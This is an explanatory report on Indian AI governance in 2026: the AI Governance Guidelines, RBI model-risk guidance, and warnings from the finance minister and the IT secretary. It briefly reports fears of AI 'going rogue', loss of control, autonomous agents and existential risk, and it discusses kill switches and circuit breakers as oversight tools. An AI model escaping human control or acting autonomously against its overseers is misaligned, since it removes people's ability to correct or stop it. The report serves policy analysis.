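# Indian officials' warnings about AI and the debate over a dedicated AI law, September 2026

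## India's AI policy before September 2026

In September 2026, two senior Indian officials warned publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). On 11 September the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, spoke of cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion and election interference, according to Syed's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections* (2026). About a week later S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), accepted that AI carries an existential risk, as Business Today reported in *AI’s existential risk is real, but India must harness its productivity gains* (2026). Nine months earlier, the government had told Parliament that India did not need a new law for AI.

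India still has no dedicated AI law. On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to publish a consultation paper on regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the consultation paper was delayed (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

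A dedicated AI law, which Indian officials often call a "horizontal" law, is a single statute for AI that applies across sectors. The alternative is to apply general laws and each industry's rules to AI as cases come up. An AI agent (officials also speak of "agentic AI") is a system that carries out a task in several steps by acting itself, such as by browsing the web, sending messages or making payments. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

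### Who decides, and what they can do without a new statute

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest official account of who is responsible for what. MeitY published the framework on 5 November 2025, and it was the basis of Indian AI policy until the middle of 2026. It gives MeitY the lead on AI and leaves enforcement to the bodies that already supervise each industry.

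MeitY's main legal tool is the Information Technology Act of 2000, which lets the ministry make binding rules without returning to Parliament, provided they stay within the Act's scope. The ministry used this power to create India's first binding duties specific to AI, which took effect on 20 February 2026 and concern deepfakes and other realistic synthetic media, according to the law firm CMS in *AI laws and regulation in India*. Platforms such as X and Instagram must take down synthetic content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). But the rules apply only to intermediaries, roughly the companies that carry or store other people's content, so they place no new duty on a hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example.

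The ministry can also regulate personal data. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the Act needed detailed rules, which the government notified on 13 November 2025, eight days after the Guidelines came out. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, gave the notification date in a parliamentary answer.

The government also has some influence over how AI developers behave through subsidies and shareholdings, which require no new law. By August 2025 its IndiaAI Mission was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. It was also backing four start-ups to build Indian models, covering up to a quarter of their computing costs, with 40% of that support as grants and 60% in exchange for equity. However, the Guidelines contain no safety conditions attached to this support.

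The Guidelines make the finance ministry jointly responsible for AI in the financial sector with the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and the regulator of banks and payment systems. The ministry does not lead on AI in general. The RBI is the best known of several regulators that each supervise one industry. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) covers the stock market, and other bodies cover insurance and telecoms. Within its own field, a regulator can issue rules, enforce the law, supervise firms and handle complaints. The RBI could therefore tell banks how to supervise an AI agent that makes payments without a new law. The committee that wrote the Guidelines acknowledged that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

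Only Parliament can pass a dedicated AI law. MeitY can prepare a draft, but Krishnan declined to give a date when asked in July 2026 when one might appear. Members of Parliament can also question ministers and publish committee reports, which advise the government but do not bind it. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented one such report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, to both houses on 30 March 2026.

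### The AI Governance Guidelines

The Guidelines began with an advisory group that the government set up in 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee's draft went out for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025, MeitY appointed a drafting committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Most of the other members came from government, though none came from a sector regulator. One came from a law firm and one from a software industry think tank.

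The central choice in the Guidelines is to govern the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. A model that screens loan applicants is a matter for the RBI because it screens loan applicants, and the same model in a clinic is a matter for health authorities. The committee adapted its seven principles, which it called *sutras*, from a set that an RBI committee had published for the financial sector in August 2025:

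- Trust is the Foundation: people will not take up AI at scale unless they trust the technology and the institutions around it.
- People First: humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible. Human oversight, meaning that a person can review, stop or reverse what a system does, belongs here.
- Innovation over Restraint: "all other things being equal", responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
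- Fairness and Equity: systems should not discriminate, in particular against marginalised communities.
- Accountability: responsibility should follow a firm's function, the risk of harm and the care the firm took.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations, to the extent technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should detect anomalies, give early warning and use resources sparingly.

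Most of these principles would fit in almost any country's AI policy. Innovation over Restraint is the distinctive one, since it ranks one aim above another and so gives officials a default in close cases. Its practical effect is unclear because it applies only when other things are equal, which they seldom are. An official who thinks a system is dangerous can always argue that this condition has not been met.

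The recommendations fall into six areas.

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Widen access to data and computing power; connect AI to India's public digital systems for identity and payments |
| Capacity building | Train officials, police, regulators and the public |
| Policy and regulation | Review existing laws for gaps and amend them where needed; set standards for authenticating content; let firms test new systems in "sandboxes" with limited legal immunity |
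| Risk mitigation | Classify risks in a way that fits Indian conditions; build a national database of AI incidents; encourage voluntary codes; require human oversight in sensitive sectors |
| Accountability | Scale liability to function, risk and diligence; give users a way to complain; publish guidance on how current laws apply |
| Institutions | Create a coordinating group and an expert committee; fund the AI Safety Institute |

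The phrase "techno-legal approach" recurs throughout the document and appears in nearly every official statement since. It means combining legal duties with technical measures that help to enforce them. The committee's worked example is an Indian financial data-sharing system whose software passes on a person's data only with a consent token, which records the person's permission. The committee considered extending this design to the training of AI models, but acknowledged that privacy tools can reduce a model's performance and that controlling the training data does little to control what the model does afterwards.

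The committee sorted the risks of AI into malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risk, threats to national security and loss of control. The last is closest to what Krishnan would talk about in September 2026, but the committee said it "could disrupt public order and safety", which is far less severe than human extinction. For systems that act too fast for a person to supervise, such as high-speed trading programs, it suggested circuit breakers, which halt a system once it crosses a set limit. It also noted that AI agents might require a rethink of current approaches to governance. The glossary has an entry for agentic AI but none for frontier models or existential risk.

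Three bodies were to implement the framework. The AI Governance Group, a small, permanent committee of ministries and regulators chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief it on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The AI Safety Institute, which already existed under the IndiaAI Mission, would test systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The power to punish companies would stay with the sector regulators rather than pass to any of the three bodies.

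### Why the Guidelines bind no company

The Guidelines are a committee's recommendations. MeitY did not issue them as rules under the IT Act or any other statute, so a firm cannot be penalised merely for ignoring them, though it remains liable if its conduct breaks any law. The committee recommended that authorities "mandate" complaint mechanisms and "require" human oversight, but ministries and regulators would have to turn these recommendations into rules before companies had to obey them.

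The committee offered incentives instead of penalties: access to sandboxes, government certification, technical help, and venture capital for firms with responsible practices. It hoped that pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings would also push firms to act responsibly. Companies would report AI incidents to the national database voluntarily and without threat of penalty, because the committee reasoned that they would otherwise not report them. It said regulators should avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they considered them necessary.

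The committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured, and suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months. It said India did not need a dedicated AI law "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". The action plan puts amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws for emerging risks in the long term, without giving a year for either. A government that later decided to legislate could therefore reasonably claim to be carrying out the Guidelines' plan early.

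### The December 2025 statement and what followed

On 16 December 2025, Krishnan told an industry meeting that the government preferred to use existing laws, such as the data protection Act, and to avoid new AI laws unless "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

Three days later Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a new horizontal AI law was not required at this stage, in line with the government's overall approach. The Press Information Bureau published the official text as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The Guidelines created no new statutory mechanisms, such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and relied on the IT Act, the data protection Act and the rules of each sector.

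He also told them that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", and the government used that line as the headline. The claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement. The Guidelines have no legal force, so any restriction has to come from existing laws. The claim is therefore true only if those laws already cover the high-risk uses that matter, and supporters and opponents of a dedicated law disagree about whether they do.

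India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a Press Information Bureau explainer dated 15 February and tied to the summit, stressed "AI for All", which meant spreading AI through farming, health care, education and public services, and preventing its concentration in a few firms or places. The explainer repeated the Guidelines' list of risks, including loss of control, but gave far more prominence to adoption and Indian capacity, including a target of 100,000 subsidised processors.

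The coordinating body was formed in April with a changed name and membership. MeitY constituted the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. Vaishnaw became chair, a role the Guidelines had meant for the Principal Scientific Adviser, with Prasada as deputy, according to the ministry's announcement in The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. The group's brief includes examining AI's effect on jobs and sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The expert committee followed within days, as the state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

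The group that MeitY set up has no seats for the RBI, SEBI, the telecoms and competition regulators or the Data Protection Board, all of which had seats in the committee's original design. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the omission a notable gap. Ministers can consult regulators outside the group, but the government's case for doing without a dedicated law depended on regulators coordinating how they apply existing rules, and the group is responsible for that coordination.

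Vaishnaw said in June that the IT Act predated modern AI and that India might need a new legal framework, and in July Krishnan said the time had probably come to consider a separate law, The Pioneer reported. Officials had therefore begun to move towards a law before the September warnings.

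## The finance minister's position: institutions must answer for AI

In her speech of 11 September, Sitharaman argued that the people and institutions that use AI must answer for what it does, and she asked companies and regulators to build the safeguards to make that possible. The speech did little to advance the idea of a dedicated AI law. She spoke in Mumbai on the last day of the Global Fintech Fest, a four-day conference for the payments and financial technology industry. Agentic AI was one of the conference's themes, according to IANS's *FM Sitharaman urges RBI to 'sharpen capability' of digital Rupee platform* (2026). Most of her advice was for banks, payment firms and their supervisors, but her starkest remarks were about the companies that build frontier models.

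### The warnings

She called AI a "double-edged sword" because it can help a bank detect fraud but also lets attackers automate larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks, according to Business Standard's *FM calls for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid technology evolution* (2026). The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) reports that she also said AI speeds up financial decisions and transactions, so fraud and ordinary failures can spread faster too.

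She had been concerned about the cyber risk since at least April, when she and Vaishnaw met the banks to discuss whether attackers could use new AI models to exploit software flaws. She called that threat unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). Lenders seem to agree. The Statesman's *AI’s Governance Sutras ~ II* reports that in an RBI survey published in June, 33 banks and ten large non-bank lenders ranked AI-enabled cyber threats as the biggest risk of the coming year, ahead of ransomware and phishing.

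On elections, she was concerned about tailored persuasion. She said AI can use a record of what a person watches, reacts to and cares about to choose content meant to shift their opinions without their noticing, according to a Telugu-language report, *ఎన్నికల ఫలితాలపై AI ప్రభావం* (Kumar, 2026). A political campaign that used such methods could sway voters and perhaps the result. India's rules on synthetic media, in force since February, would cover a faked video of a candidate, but probably not a text message written to suit one voter's worries.

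Sitharaman discussed the possibility of AI "going rogue", citing a researcher who had resigned from the American AI developer Anthropic over fears that self-improving AI would kill people. She asked, without answering, whether everyone should examine the warning closely or assume that it was overstated. She said she raised it to stress accountability, not to cause alarm. She then asked the global AI industry who would reassure the public, who would demonstrate that safeguards were keeping pace, and where was the collective effort to provide credible answers.

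Sitharaman said that unless safeguards arrived quickly and kept up with the technology, society at large would have to deal with the consequences, which she called "an unsustainable distribution of risk". A developer that releases a powerful model early collects the revenue, while people who had no say in the release share the damage if the model causes harm. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedies are liability, taxes and regulation, all of which need legal force. Press accounts of the speech do not mention her proposing any of these for AI developers.

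### Her argument

The finance minister's proposals start from the premise that "AI may assist judgement, but responsibility must remain human and institutional." A bank that uses a model to make a decision has still made that decision and cannot blame the software.

If an institution must answer for a decision, someone there has to be able to reconstruct, explain and reverse it. Doing this for every automated output would take a great deal of work, so Sitharaman called for more review, explanation and appeal where a decision has more serious consequences. A model that freezes someone's account needs far more of this than a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours.

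She applied the same scale to the systems themselves, calling for more scrutiny of riskier uses before deployment and continuously afterwards. The continued scrutiny is presumably meant to catch models that pass their tests but fail once customers, markets or criminals change their behaviour. She also asked for built-in checks, human oversight and circuit breakers.

Sitharaman told regulators, boards and top managers that they could not leave this work to technology teams. She said they should know where their institution uses AI, which decisions it influences, what data it relies on and what could happen if it fails. This is a lot to ask of a bank board, whose members may know far more about credit than about machine learning.

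She also warned against refusing AI, saying that institutions that rely entirely on old systems could lose competitiveness and eventually fade out. Both newspapers report her as saying that the real choice lay between responsible adoption and well-managed adoption. These options barely differ, so she presumably meant that institutions should adopt AI and manage it well.

The RBI's leaders had made much of the same case at the same conference. On 9 September a deputy governor, Rohit Jain, said that a customer deserves more than being told "the model said so", and that an institution that outsources the computation is still responsible for the consequences. *Emerging Technologies in Finance* (Jain, 2026), the full text of the speech, describes a scale of scrutiny that runs from a tool that summarises an internal document to a system that approves credit or moves money by itself. Jain also warned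 that if many banks depend on the same few model suppliers, one error can hit all of them at once, however well each bank governs its own systems. That risk is largely missing from the accounts of Sitharaman's speech.

### Coordination, and no request for a statute

Sitharaman asked financial regulators, competition authorities, data protection authorities and cybersecurity agencies to be clear about who is responsible for what, and to have a reliable way of working together. She said a financial activity should not escape oversight just because it falls between two sectors or because a technology platform provides it instead of a bank. A day earlier, the RBI's governor had warned firms against building a business around the gaps between regulatory categories, in *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance* (Malhotra, 2026).

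The government had just set up MeitY's coordinating group, but the group has no seats for most of the regulators Sitharaman named. It does not provide what she asked for, whether or not she meant to criticise it.

Finance does have a forum, the Financial Stability and Development Council, which Sitharaman chairs. On 23 October it named the AI boom and rising global bond yields as risks to financial stability, according to Business Standard's *FSDC flags AI boom, rising global bond yields as financial stability risks* (2026). Listing AI alongside bond yields suggests that the council was thinking mainly of financial markets, which is a different worry from AI systems that misbehave.

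She does not appear to have asked for a new law. Business Standard, The Hitavada and IANS report calls for safeguards, oversight or coordination, but none reports a call for an AI law. She said she had discussed with the RBI whether a regulatory approach could address emerging AI risks without stifling innovation, which points towards rules from the central bank.

This was consistent with her remarks in September 2025, when she said that regulation should sprint if technology sprints, but should not wipe out the technology (Chitravanshi and Saha, 2025, *In AI world, regulation must keep pace with tech*).

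### Nageswaran's warning in August

The government's Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, had made a similar appeal on 7 August at a fintech festival in New Delhi. He said that people usually ignore risks until they become real, and that the financial sector would not have "the luxury of time" to react later. Recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously were one reason to focus on safety and security, according to IANS's *CEA Nageswaran urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026).

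ANI's *India Needs Proactive AI Safety in Finance* (2026) reports that Nageswaran wanted humans to stay in the loop and warned that AI must not become "a filter for exclusion". The concern is that models that help lenders judge creditworthiness may also exclude people about whom little data exists.

Sitharaman and Nageswaran differ slightly on AI's benefits. Sitharaman treated falling behind on AI as a danger to institutions. Nageswaran expected AI to improve credit assessment and give earlier warning of financial stress, but thought a balanced judgement of its costs and benefits would have to wait until the enthusiasm in financial markets had subsided. If the gains are uncertain, a bank has less reason to adopt AI quickly. Nageswaran's remarks, as the two agencies report them, contain no proposal for a statute and leave "proactive" undefined.

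### A platform for dealing with foreign regulators

The only new body Sitharaman suggested considering was a "federated industry platform" that would give Indian technology companies a collective voice in regulatory discussions abroad. She said that AI and fintech firms operate across borders, while the laws on data, licensing, cybersecurity, tax and consumer protection remain largely national.

According to The Hitavada, the platform could talk to foreign governments, look for standards that countries could make compatible, share cybersecurity and data practices, and guide members through licensing regimes. It could also help members find partners and earn money from their intellectual property abroad. Smaller firms would probably gain the most, since a large exporter can already hire lawyers in every market.

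The proposal is more about trade than safety. A body that represents companies would have little reason to argue for stricter rules, though shared security practices might do some good. Sitharaman's one condition for going global was that technology companies must pay tax where they earn their profits.

### What financial regulators already expect

India has gone furthest in finance towards turning such principles into instructions. This began with the *FREE-AI Committee Report*, which the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published on 13 August 2025. FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired the committee, and Ravindran, who later chaired the drafting of the national Guidelines, was a member. MeitY's committee adapted the report's seven principles.

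The committee made 26 recommendations. To encourage AI, it proposed shared data and computing power, a sandbox, financial models built in India and a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk tools. To contain the risks, it wanted every regulated firm to have a board-approved AI policy. Firms would also cover AI in their product approvals, audits and incident reports, and tell customers when they were dealing with AI.

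Between February and May 2025, the RBI also surveyed 612 banks and other lenders that together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, about 21%, were using or developing AI. The smallest urban cooperative banks reported no use. The survey shows what firms were doing about 16 months before Sitharaman set out her requirements.

| Sitharaman's requirement | Closest practice in the survey | Share of the 127 firms using AI |
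|---|---|---|
| People stay responsible | A human takes part in the process | 28% |
| Explanation | Tools that show which factors drove a result | 15% |
| Review and appeal | Audit logs | 18% |
| Scrutiny before deployment | Tests for bias and fairness | 35% |
| Scrutiny after deployment | Checks for drift, as data or model behaviour changes | 21% |
| Scrutiny after deployment | Real-time monitoring of performance | 14% |

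These figures look worse than they are, because most firms used simple rule-based systems or moderately complex models, and a fixed rule needs no special tool to explain it. But credit underwriting accounted for almost 14% of the AI applications in use or development, and review and explanation matter most for decisions like those on loans. Only a third of respondents, mainly large banks, had any board-level framework for overseeing AI.

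Some of what Sitharaman asked for was already in the RBI's general rules, which apply whatever technology a bank uses. A bank remains liable for functions it outsources. A digital lender that judges creditworthiness from a borrower's economic profile must do so in a way that auditors can check. Banks must run a complaints system. But the consumer rules do not mention AI, and the committee called it "desirable" for banks to let customers challenge AI decisions.

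The main step since then has been guidance on "model risk", the risk that a model is wrong or that someone misuses it. The RBI published a draft on 24 June 2026 and issued the guidance on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. In the June text, the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the overlap with Sitharaman's argument is close:

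- A firm is accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, including those it buys.
- It sorts models into risk tiers by their importance, their complexity and, for AI, how much autonomy they have.
- Models in the highest tier need approval from the board's risk committee.
- People who did not build or use a model validate it before and after deployment.
- Models that matter most to customers must meet higher standards of explainability.

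ThePrint (2026) reported that the draft also called for ways to override or shut off AI models, including a "kill switch". This is similar to Sitharaman's circuit breaker.

The RBI's draft is softer than Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) suggested in describing it as rules that would require banks to act. The draft sets out what firms "should" do and is presented as a set of principles meant to assist them. The RBI's binding Directions override it wherever the two conflict. The RBI left room for further requirements on AI models, and Malhotra said in September that work on a comprehensive AI governance framework for finance was still under way. Sixteen months after the FREE-AI report, its main product was guidance, and the duties that clearly bound banks were mostly older ones that do not mention AI.

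SEBI has gone further on accountability. Its Regulation 16C, in force since 10 February 2025, makes market intermediaries such as brokers accountable for every AI system they deploy, according to The Statesman. SEBI also requires firms to register each algorithmic trading strategy with the exchange and give it a unique identifier before it goes live, a rule that became mandatory for everyone on 1 April 2026. A broader SEBI consultation paper from June 2025 covers ethics, transparency, auditability and fairness.

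### An illustration: a model refuses a loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman who runs a tailoring shop applies to her bank for ₹300,000 to buy sewing machines. A model the bank bought from a software company scores the application and rejects it within seconds.

Under Sitharaman's first principle, the bank is responsible for the refusal. The branch manager cannot send the applicant to the software company, and the bank cannot cite the company's test certificates in its defence. The June draft says the same, and tells banks to validate the models they buy themselves, whatever assurance the supplier gives.

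A refused business loan can change someone's life, so review, explanation and appeal all apply. The bank tells the applicant what counted against her, such as irregular deposits and no credit history. She can then explain that most of her customers pay in cash and show the bank her order book. A loan officer reviews the case again and needs the power to reverse the decision, because the appeal is worthless if the officer can only read out the score.

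The bank should have begun scrutinising the model long before she applied. It puts the model in a high-risk tier because the model determines who gets credit, has independent staff test it, and checks whether it treats some groups of customers unfairly, both before and after launch. Suppose the bank finds that the model rejects women with small businesses far more often than men with similar repayment records. That finding could lead the bank to correct the model for everyone, whereas an appeal would fix only one refusal.

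The board should know that the bank uses this model to decide small business loans, and what data the model draws on. If the supplier sent out an update and refusals doubled overnight, a circuit breaker would stop the model at a preset limit and hand applications back to loan officers until the bank found the cause.

The applicant might not have done better without AI, since a loan officer with no credit history to go on might also have refused her. In August, TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reported Malhotra's argument that AI can approve loans that humans would have turned down. The FREE-AI committee hoped that lenders would use data such as utility payments to reach people like her. Sitharaman's last point applies here, because a bank that rejects such tools altogether may go on excluding the same people.

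### Do principles without penalties change anything?

One objection to Sitharaman's position is that institutions can agree with it without changing what they do. Review, testing and appeals cost money and slow down lending. A bank that skips them saves money immediately, while its customers bear much of the harm. In the press accounts, she attached no penalty, deadline or enforcing authority to her requirements. The RBI's survey partly supports the objection, since few firms had built these safeguards on their own initiative. But firms answered the survey before the FREE-AI report came out, so it cannot show how they respond once their regulator has told them what it expects.

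The RBI's slow pace is a further problem for someone who wants safeguards quickly. It published its first draft on the subject, which covered only credit models, on 5 August 2024, according to its *RBI invites public comments on the draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles’* (2026). The final guidance came 28 months later. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

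The best reply is that firms have more reason to follow principles when their supervisor issues them. The RBI inspects the banks it regulates, and a bank that ignores its guidance will have to explain why, particularly after something has gone wrong. The RBI can also turn guidance into binding Directions without waiting for Parliament, as SEBI did when it put accountability for AI into a regulation. SEBI can also impose large financial costs under its general powers. In July 2025, it impounded about ₹48 billion in alleged unlawful gains from a US-based trading group that it accused of manipulating a share index.

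Jain's reason for starting with principles was that if a regulator writes detailed rules too early, the technology may change before they take effect, though a regulator that waits too long may find the technology already embedded. Holding firms to outcomes, such as fair treatment of customers, spares the regulator from guessing which technology they will use.

This reply is fairly convincing for banks but weaker for fintech companies, many of which fall outside the RBI's prudential rules. Malhotra thinks young firms should be outside those rules, and on 10 September he announced the recognition of a second industry body to set standards for the sector. The reply does not apply to hospitals or employers, which have no comparable financial supervisor.

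It is weakest for the companies Sitharaman addressed her questions to. The RBI can tell an Indian bank to demand documents and audit rights from its AI supplier, and to limit its use of a model if the supplier will not explain it. A developer that wants Indian banks as customers therefore has a commercial reason to cooperate. But this gives the RBI no say over how quickly the developer builds its next model or what tests it runs before release, which were the concerns behind Sitharaman's warning about AI going rogue.

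## The IT secretary's position: accept the danger and pursue the gains

Krishnan said the existential risk from AI was real, Business Today reported on 18 September. Sitharaman had asked whether the warnings about rogue AI were overstated and left the question open. Krishnan also said that India must take the productivity gains from AI and that the government's position on regulation was evolving. As the top civil servant in the ministry that would draft an AI law, he has more direct influence than she does over what it might contain.

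His remarks came during an international argument about whether to pause AI development. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers had recently given stark public warnings about frontier models. The US government opposed a halt because it feared losing its lead to China, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). On 17 September Vaishnaw said that AI's risks to users made regulation necessary. He thought AI safeguards were harder to imagine than nuclear ones, because nuclear technology is physical.

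Krishnan also said that the government was considering an AI governance group, although MeitY had already set up its AI Governance and Economic Group in April. He may have meant additional groups, or a group closer to the Guidelines' original design, which had seats for the main regulators.

### How his view changed

When MeitY published the Guidelines in November 2025, Krishnan put innovation first. He said that "regulation is not the priority today" but that the government would act if needed, as Aryan reported in *Centre's primary focus is to ensure AI innovation* (2025).

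In a conversation with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, on 8 December 2025, he gave three reasons for not rushing "headlong" into tight regulation (*Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). He said existing laws already dealt with deepfakes and personal data. In other areas, he thought it was too early to legislate, and India could first see how AI laws worked elsewhere. He also expected AI companies to comply voluntarily, as social media companies often had.

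The IT secretary described MeitY as primarily a promoter of the industry, though it does some regulating. He also said that India had tried to shift the emphasis of its February summit from safety to what AI could do for human development. Nine months after these remarks, he was talking about existential risk.

Other officials were discussing a law before the IT secretary did so publicly. In April, the new governance group was expected to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). Vaishnaw hinted at a law in June.

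Krishnan spoke on 3 July, on the sidelines of an industry cybersecurity event in Delhi. He said new rules under existing laws had addressed the first concerns about AI, but "We may need to make a new law", Kumar reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026). According to The Pioneer, he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and he now thought "the time is getting right".

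By 19 July he had told the business channel NDTV Profit in an interview that India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules", with safeguards that AI platforms must follow but that would not stifle innovation. According to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), his main evidence that opinion had changed was that the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulating AI, was now regulating access to some frontier models.

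The American example is weaker than it looks. He may have meant Washington's June export order, which limited foreigners' use of two models. A country can restrict who uses a model for strategic reasons without believing that its own developers need a safety law.

The bigger change, from voluntary compliance in December to safeguards that companies "must follow" in July, came before his remark about existential risk. His explicit statements about a separate law also date from July, when he was talking about deepfakes, cybersecurity and new threats in general. In September he said, more vaguely, that the government's position was evolving. So his September warning does not explain why India began to consider a law.

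### Pax Silica and the fear of losing access

Krishnan wants the gains from AI but worries that India could lose access to the technology. He has conducted much of his diplomacy on this through Pax Silica, a US-led framework for securing supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. India was not a founding member when the United States launched the framework in December 2025. It signed the declaration on the last day of its own AI summit in February 2026, according to CESCUBE's *AI and the Securitization of Critical Infrastructure*. The framework's aims include reducing dependence on a few suppliers, preventing economic coercion and keeping emerging technologies governed by democratic societies.

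Pax Silica is mainly an arrangement about supply, but it may have some influence on an Indian law. Krishnan said in July that India had exchanged notes with both Pax Silica and the European Union on what AI regulation could look like.

Krishnan attended the second Pax Silica summit in Washington in June, the same month the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' use of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He asked American officials what their concerns were and how the United States could be a reliable supplier. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). A hospital system or government service that relies on a foreign model could stop working overnight if the supplier's government changed its export rules.

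He came away with the understanding that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". ANI's account mentions no written commitment, and Washington decides who counts as a trusted partner, so India has reason both to stay on good terms with the United States and to want an alternative.

### The case for domestic capacity

On 13 July, Krishnan said India had "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in AI, by which he meant models, data and computing infrastructure (The Pioneer, *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats*, 2026).

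He was launching a report on digital threats to banks, insurers and payment firms. Like Sitharaman, he thought AI helped defenders as well as attackers, so part of his argument was that a country that stayed away from AI would face improved attacks without improved defences. The report, which MeitY released with India's cyber-incident agencies and the security company SISA, found that six of the seven predictions in the previous year's edition had come true at full scale. The publishers were judging their own forecasts and may have been generous, but other evidence also suggests that attackers are putting AI to use quickly.

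In the CSIS conversation, Krishnan said AI was probably India's one opportunity to "leapfrog", meaning to skip stages of development and reach at least middle or upper-middle income. White-collar jobs make up a smaller share of employment in India than in rich countries, so he thought Indians saw AI as less of a threat. He also wanted models trained on enough Indian data, including data in Indian languages, to avoid bias and reflect the country's cultures.

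He also explained why the IndiaAI Mission subsidises the people who use processors. MeitY had considered paying part of the cost of new data centres but worried that this would limit how much companies built. It expected private operators to invest to meet the subsidised demand.

Krishnan was still making this case in early December 2026, when he said that India should develop its own products in robotics and "physical AI" rather than only support innovations created elsewhere (IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026)).

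At the Washington summit, Krishnan said there was broad recognition that no country could build the whole AI ecosystem by itself. Domestic capacity is better understood as insurance, because a second-best Indian model is worth having if a foreign one might become unavailable.

### Why India might carry on despite the danger

These statements, together with what his ministry said a few days after his warning, make a serious argument against holding back.

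If AI does threaten human survival, the threat comes mostly from frontier models, which foreign companies build. An Indian pause would not remove these models or slow those companies down, and India would suffer along with everyone else if one of the models caused a catastrophe. Pausing would therefore make India almost no safer, and the country would give up higher productivity, better cyber defences and some independence from foreign suppliers.

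Unnamed IT ministry officials said on 21 September that India had no reason to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it," Business Standard reported. They added that India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models and wanted applications and models that worked for its people. Analysts who spoke to CNA broadly agreed, saying India's more immediate concern was wider adoption and its consequences (CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026)).

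This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, partly because there is little sign that the United States or China would follow India's example.

### Does accepting existential risk call for more?

The argument is much weaker against regulation than against a pause. Few responses to AI risk would require India to give up as much as a pause would, so other measures can be justified even if a pause is not.

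If a measure lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save about 1,400 of India's roughly 1.4 billion people in expectation, before counting anyone abroad or any future generations. A pause might well cause more deaths than that, since slower growth in a poor country also kills people. But a safety condition on subsidised processors, or a requirement that developers share their test results, would do very little harm by comparison. Such measures can be worthwhile even if India has only a tiny influence on the risk.

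Several commentators thought India should do more. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), a column from August, called for stronger evaluation, oversight and resilience, a position somewhere between a pause and light rules. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article published on the day of the Business Today report, argued that Indian legislation could use three levers immediately. Another column, Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities.

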